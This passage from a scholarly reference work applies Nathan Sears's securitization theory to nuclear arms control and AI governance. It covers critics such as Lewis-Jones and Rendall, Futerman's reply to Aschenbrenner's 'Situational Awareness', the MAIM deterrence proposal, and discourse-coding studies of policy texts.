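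Belfield also asked why the list omits limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. Many American strategists had come to believe that such defenses would make nuclear war more likely. A country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument in 1967, but in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit themselves to two defended sites each. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

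Sears could have replied that nobody securitized missile defense on behalf of humanity, since each government was protecting its own ability to retaliate. That would justify leaving the case out of his survey, but it would also mean that two bitter rivals accepted a major restraint for national reasons. If he included it, he would have a success that fits his variables, since power was steadier and Soviet beliefs had changed, but he would have to explain why the humanity narrative had so little to do with it.

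Researchers also disagree about how to code the nuclear cases. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas Sears counted non-proliferation and nuclear winter as partial successes. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) shows why both readings are possible. After the Baruch Plan failed, states eventually agreed on test bans and non-proliferation, and they shared safety technologies that made an accidental or unauthorized launch less likely. These measures reduced the danger but left the arsenals in place, a mixed result that a yes-or-no coding captures poorly.

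### What so few cases can show about cause

Three variables, each either favorable or unfavorable, give eight possible combinations. Sears's two historical cases are near the extremes, with all three variables unfavorable in 1946 and most of them favorable around 1970. Comparing the cases supports the claim that the variables matter together, but it can't show which of them affected the outcome, or whether two would have been enough. To separate their effects, a researcher would want mixed cases, such as one where leaders fear the shared danger during an unstable transition of power.

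Close study of a few cases can trace decision-makers' reasoning in a way that a larger comparison can't. If minutes and letters show that officials accepted that the bomb endangered everyone but rejected control because they feared the rival more, even a single case is good evidence for Sears's mechanism. Truman's remark about the gun is such evidence. Soviet reasoning is much harder to trace, because Stalin did not have to persuade anyone or leave a record of his doubts.

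Sears's argument also risks being circular. If a researcher infers from the great powers' choice to compete that the national securitization narrative prevailed, that narrative cannot then explain the choice. The argument works only where Sears can identify the dominant narrative from what people said before the decision.

### Identity or lock-in

Two later writers accept that states have failed to protect humanity from nuclear weapons but explain it differently. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear deterrence puts the state's own survival at risk and that leaders know it, since Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Lewis-Jones concludes that states that rely on deterrence cannot really be pursuing survival.

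His alternative is *ontological security*, which means having a stable sense of who one is. The international relations scholar Brent Steele argues that states value this more than physical safety, and the theorist Jennifer Mitzen argues that even a dangerous routine can provide it. A government in a long rivalry knows who its enemies are and what its own role is. On this view, nuclear states keep their weapons partly because being a nuclear power has become part of their identity, which disarmament would threaten. Lewis-Jones cites NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

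The danger of nuclear deterrence does not by itself show that states keep nuclear weapons because of their identity. A government can know that deterrence might kill everyone and still think that disarming first would be riskier for its own country. That would be bad for humanity, but it would not require any attachment to nuclear status. NATO's declaration is conditional on other countries' weapons, so it can equally be read as a statement of ordinary deterrence.

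His diagnosis is also in some tension with his view that states must come to see existential security as serving their national interest. If they already put identity ahead of survival, telling them their survival is at stake may not move them. He also appeals to identity itself. Following the political theorist Thomas Doyle, he argues that threatening mass killing contradicts the liberal values democracies claim at home, so disarmament would restore a more coherent sense of self. He hopes illiberal powers would accept a similar bargain if it protected their national power. This is the least developed part of the argument, and it isn't obvious why Russia or China would find it attractive.

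Rendall builds on Sears but emphasizes time more. His first point is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage people don't agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they do, institutions have formed around it and it is hard to remove. This happened with atomic weapons after 1945.

His second point is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer while making the worst possible war far more destructive. At the illustrative 1 percent annual risk used earlier, a leader who serves eight years has about a 92 percent chance of leaving office before such a war happens, but the chance of one within two centuries is about 87 percent. People alive now get most of the benefit while later generations bear much of the expected harm, so each generation may be tempted to accept the same risk until the war happens.

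Rendall does not claim that voters reason so coldly. Surveys from the Cold War and since suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. In research from the 1980s, people tended to see nuclear war as a problem for the distant future, or as something they could do nothing about.

Rendall thinks the same logic probably applies to cooling the planet by spraying sulfates into the upper atmosphere, and possibly to AI. Making AI safe may be a long and messy process, he thinks, and a solution might not last, so the risk could look small in any one year but grow large over many. Many other writers treat advanced AI as a danger to get through once, after which a system that reliably does what people want would keep them safe. Rendall borrows an image from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,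 in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung multiplies their money by five, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung it is. A company that discounts the future can always find a reason to climb one more rung.

The years after the Cold War help distinguish these explanations. Rivalry between Washington and Moscow had faded, and American power was unusually secure. If rivalry is the main obstacle, as Sears held, the two governments should have seriously attempted to abolish nuclear weapons then. They made deep cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads. This counts against rivalry as the whole explanation. It is consistent with both later accounts, since governments might have kept the weapons as part of a national identity or because the danger no longer seemed urgent. Sears's theory would gain support if governments accepted demanding limits when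 rivalry eased and abandoned them when it returned. The decline of arms control since about 2000 fits the second half of that pattern.

States that keep nuclear weapons for their standing, while seeing little military use for them, would be evidence for Lewis-Jones. Tony Blair came close to describing this in his 2010 memoir. He could see the case against replacing Britain's nuclear submarines, but he thought that giving them up would lower the country's status too much. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as apartheid was ending. It seems to have disarmed because its identity had changed, but the military threat had also changed, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them, at about the same time.

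If Rendall is right, we would expect states to act after close calls, when a rare danger briefly becomes vivid, and then to do less. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits this pattern, since within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. His account also implies that restraint gets harder as a technology spreads through an economy and an army, even between countries on good terms. It would count against his account if states gave up a dangerous technology long after coming to depend on it, without a disaster or a cheap substitute to prompt them.

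## National security and human survival in AI governance

Artificial intelligence was the only one of the three cases Sears studied closely that was still under way when he finished. The abstract of his dissertation, reprinted in *Nathan A Sears 1987-2023*, dates the case "2014-present". "Present" here means October 2022 at the latest, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the case covers an early period that has since ended.

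Prominent warnings about AI's danger to humanity multiplied in 2014. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Within a few years, governments were framing AI as a matter of national security. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

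Sears counted the episode as a failure, and his three variables fit it reasonably well. China was gaining on the United States, companies and defense ministries had more influence than the researchers who warned of extinction, and few political leaders had mentioned that risk. Still, "failure" is a strong word when the danger had not yet arrived. The bomb already existed when governments voted on a plan to control it in 1946, and by 2022 no government had put a comparable plan for AI to the others. The best reason for judging so early is that the lock-in described in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* may set in before everyone agrees on the danger. Later events have not contradicted Sears on the main point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June 2026 of an arms control agreement on AI.

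In the same years, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international network of advocacy groups, demanded a ban on autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) observe in *When stigmatization does not work* that after a decade of campaigning, no international regime had formally banned these weapons. They fault the campaign for "over-securitization". If they are right, a warning can fail because campaigners press it too hard, a possibility that Sears's three variables do not obviously account for.

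Sears meant to return to AI and, according to Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears*, had proposed a paper on "superintelligence" and "doomsday machine" scenarios in great power politics. He called the general problem the "anarchy-technology dilemma", in which a civilization learns to destroy itself before it builds the political structures to prevent that. He offered the dilemma as an explanation of why nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere.

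### Futerman's case against "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay on the coming decade of AI. He expected superintelligence soon, thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wanted the United States to build it before China. He also expected the American government to take over its development in a secret program he called "the Project".

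Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, used Sears's theory to answer Aschenbrenner that year. Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner treated the United States as the thing to protect, China as the threat, and speed and secrecy as the remedy. Sears had associated that combination with failure to control shared dangers. Futerman added that if officials believe national survival depends on winning a race, they will start one, whether or not a rival is racing.

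As part of his evidence, Futerman counted Aschenbrenner's use of certain words. "National security" appeared 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to AI's danger to the human species, while three described an "existential race" with China.

Such counts show what an author dwells on, and a ratio of five to one is hard to dismiss as chance. But a critic of national security policy could use the phrase just as often as a supporter, so the counts don't show which side the author takes. They also miss synonyms for humanity, such as "the world" or "all of us", and don't measure whether an audience accepted the claim. Futerman's reading of particular passages is better evidence. Aschenbrenner wrote, for instance, that "the United States must win", and that the scenario that most kept him awake was China or another adversary stealing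 an advanced model. These sentences directly identify the object and the threat, however often they appear.

Aschenbrenner's main reply to worries about safety was that a comfortable American lead would leave time for caution. Futerman doubted that a government that had built its lead in the name of survival would then slow down. He pointed to the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany's bomb program had failed, and to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans feared a Soviet advantage that did not exist. He also thought AI offered one advantage over the situation in 1946, because nobody yet had superintelligence and so no country would have to surrender a weapon that its rival lacked.

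The historical parallels are good, but Sears's theory supports the conclusion less firmly than Futerman suggests. In that theory, narratives depend partly on the distribution of power and leaders' existing beliefs. If rivalry with China produces the national security narrative, one essay adds little to it, and a better essay would not have removed it. Futerman acknowledged that Aschenbrenner may have gained influence by choosing the narrative that officials find easier to accept.

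Companies have since used the same language to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's advice to the US government that "economic and national security interests" were best served by policies favoring "technological dynamism and open markets". It also cites Vice President Vance's 2025 warning in Paris about adversaries turning AI into a weapon, and concludes that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. This is odd for securitization theory, since the companies invoke a threat to the nation to ask the state to do less.

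### Deterrence between rivals

One argument for the national security frame is that governments already act on it. They have intelligence services, armies and budgets for protecting the nation, and nothing similar for protecting the species. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and argue that rivals who do not trust each other can still restrain each other. Schmidt chaired the national security commission, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for its warnings about extinction.

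Their argument starts with a state that tries to build superintelligence alone. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. The rivals' survival is at stake either way, so they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could spy on the developers, bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training, hack the cooling systems of data centers, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Burying a data center deep enough to protect it would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that understands this will expect sabotage and not attempt the project. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

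They reject the alternatives on the same reasoning. A voluntary moratorium would ask armies to give up the capabilities they want, with no way to check whether others had complied. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible to satellites, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Applied to both countries, the national security frame therefore counts against the Project that Aschenbrenner uses it to support.

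They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which Belfield had criticized Sears for omitting. If states can show the same self-interested restraint with AI, humanity might get much of the protection Sears wanted without any government first making the protection of humanity its goal.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the mechanism that worried Sears. They expect that officials in a race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times higher. Sears would have blamed the national frame for that difference. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frame and rely on fear of sabotage to deter anyone from taking the risk.

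The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would trigger a response. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one. The step that Hendrycks and his coauthors fear most, fully autonomous AI research, differs only by degree from research in which AI does most of the work. A government could strike at a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. Sabotage between nuclear powers could also escalate. Futerman had raised this danger in 2024, arguing that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first, though he too saw that the prospect could push governments to cooperate. To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest agreed escalation ladders, data centers far from cities, inspections, and switches that several states could jointly use to turn systems off.

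With those additions, MAIM resembles the moratorium that they reject. They expect it to postpone superintelligence, and they want inspectors to confirm which projects are acceptable. The main difference is that MAIM is backed by force. They object that moratoriums lack verification and force, but that objection does not apply to a treaty with both. They disagree with Sears mainly about what would make such an arrangement last. He thought restraint required great powers to agree on the shared danger, while they think states' fear of one another may be enough, at least until states trust inspections more.

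### Evidence from policy texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested part of this argument on 25 American texts. The press texts came from CNN and *The New York Times*. They began with codes derived from securitization theory, added others after a first reading, and ended with thirty. They then used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They applied the code "risk" 1,135 times, about three times as often as "threat" (383).

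The language of the government texts seemed to depend on which institution produced them. The 2019 report of the national security commission mentioned China 696 times. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up nearly 44 percent of all codes. The texts that treated AI as a threat mostly came from Donald Trump's first administration, and those that treated it as a risk were more common under Joe Biden, but the two researchers call this pattern inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, leaned toward the language of risk.

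Scientists and technical organizations mostly spoke for humanity. In three joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, leading scientists described a danger to everyone and asked states to respond together. Aschenbrenner and Project 2025, a conservative agenda for the American government, were exceptions. One would expect this division between scientists and security officials from Sears's account of the 1940s. But the researchers chose the texts themselves and report no check on whether a second coder would agree with their classifications, so the proportions should not be taken as estimates for the country.

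They depart from Sears in arguing that the effects of securitization depend less on whom it is meant to protect than on how speakers describe the threat and what measures follow. A government that fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens may require safeguards in models, which would also protect foreigners. One that wants to keep its best models from China may make companies guard them better, which would also keep them from terrorists. The article cites the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. These examples show that national motives can serve humanity when the danger comes from a third party. They are less reassuring when the danger comes from the race itself, and the article accepts that national securitization can then lead to militarization, haste and even attacks on data centers.

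A second study suggests an obstacle that would remain even if the rivalry eased. For *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms occurred within 15 words of each other in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, correcting for how common each term was. "Safety" was most closely tied to "health" in the European texts and to "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability". They conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary to regulate different things: the European Union regulates a product to certify, the United States a system to make reliable, and China a service that must not disturb social order.

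The European finding is well supported, but the evidence for the American one is weak. The method divides the texts into overlapping 15-word windows. By the study's counts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, and 14 of these also contain "safety". A word used once would appear in 15 windows, so the result seems to rest on a single passage where the two words are next to each other. In the European texts, "health" appears in 975 windows, which implies at least 65 uses.

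Even if the three-way difference is real, it need not prevent an agreement on extreme dangers. Most of these documents concern ordinary regulation, such as product certification and labels on generated content. Washington and Moscow had very different ideas of security in 1972, but both could count missile sites, and they agreed to limit missiles. Governments might similarly agree to limit the computing power used in training while disagreeing about what safety means.

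### Who uses Sears

Only some of this research draws on Sears. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite his dissertation and organize much of their discussion around his two narratives. They also thank Futerman for his comments, so their application of Sears to AI is not wholly independent of his. Guo and Zhang combine securitization theory, taken from the Copenhagen School's 1998 book, with Michel Foucault's work on how governments make things governable. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) classifies kinds of general AI by combining securitization theory with the distinction between "high" politics, which concerns a state's survival, and "low" politics, such as trade. Agreement between such work and Sears may only reflect their shared starting point in securitization theory.

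*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but doesn't mention Sears in its text or references. His dissertation may have been left out because it covers ten different threats, while Hatz looked for articles, preprints and reports mainly about AI. Some of the 43 works may also cite him. Still, the omission suggests that his influence on AI governance research has been narrow, since the review discusses the Baruch Plan, one of his main cases, at length.

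The review also includes an explanation of nuclear agreements that is closer to Hendrycks's than to Sears's. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation think the non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons as in their own interest. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

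### A worked example

Two short texts illustrate the coding, which is this reference's own. One is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, a single sentence that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote in full. The other is the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| | Extinction statement (2023) | Abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humanity, implied by "extinction" | States, in the plural |
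| Threat | AI itself | A rival's bid for dominance; rogue actors armed with AI |
| Proposed measure | Make the risk "a global priority" | Sabotage of dangerous projects, nonproliferation, national competitiveness |
| Audience | Unstated; presumably governments and the public | Governments, especially of the leading AI powers |

The text in the first row is clearly humanity securitization, and the text in the second is clearly national securitization. Yet Hendrycks led the organization that published the first and is the lead author of the second. He may have changed his mind between 2023 and 2025, or he may have chosen the language that each audience would accept. Coding the texts can't settle which, because it identifies only how a text is framed and not what an author fears most.

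The extinction statement in the third row is harder to code. Sears's definition of a macrosecuritization attempt includes an offer of survival through extraordinary action, but the statement proposes no action beyond giving the problem priority. On a strict reading, it meets only part of the definition. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless classify it as treating AI as a threat, because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. Another coder could put it in the other category because it uses "risk" or "risks" twice and never uses "threat". The scientists' Beijing statement of 2024 is easier to code, since it names humanity and calls for an international governance regime.

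The result for the strategy depends on how much of the text one codes. The abstract never mentions humanity, but the chapter on losing control compares a race between several powers to "global Russian roulette" that could end in humanity's annihilation. Coding that passage instead of the abstract would produce a different referent object and a different threat.

The national text has a more definite plan than the statement for stopping a dangerous project. If the referent object determined the measures, the call for restraint would be in the statement instead, so the comparison supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that measures matter more than the referent. Sears could answer that the plan relies on threats of attack, the kind of protection he thought had stopped working, and that the abstract still calls for each state to compete.
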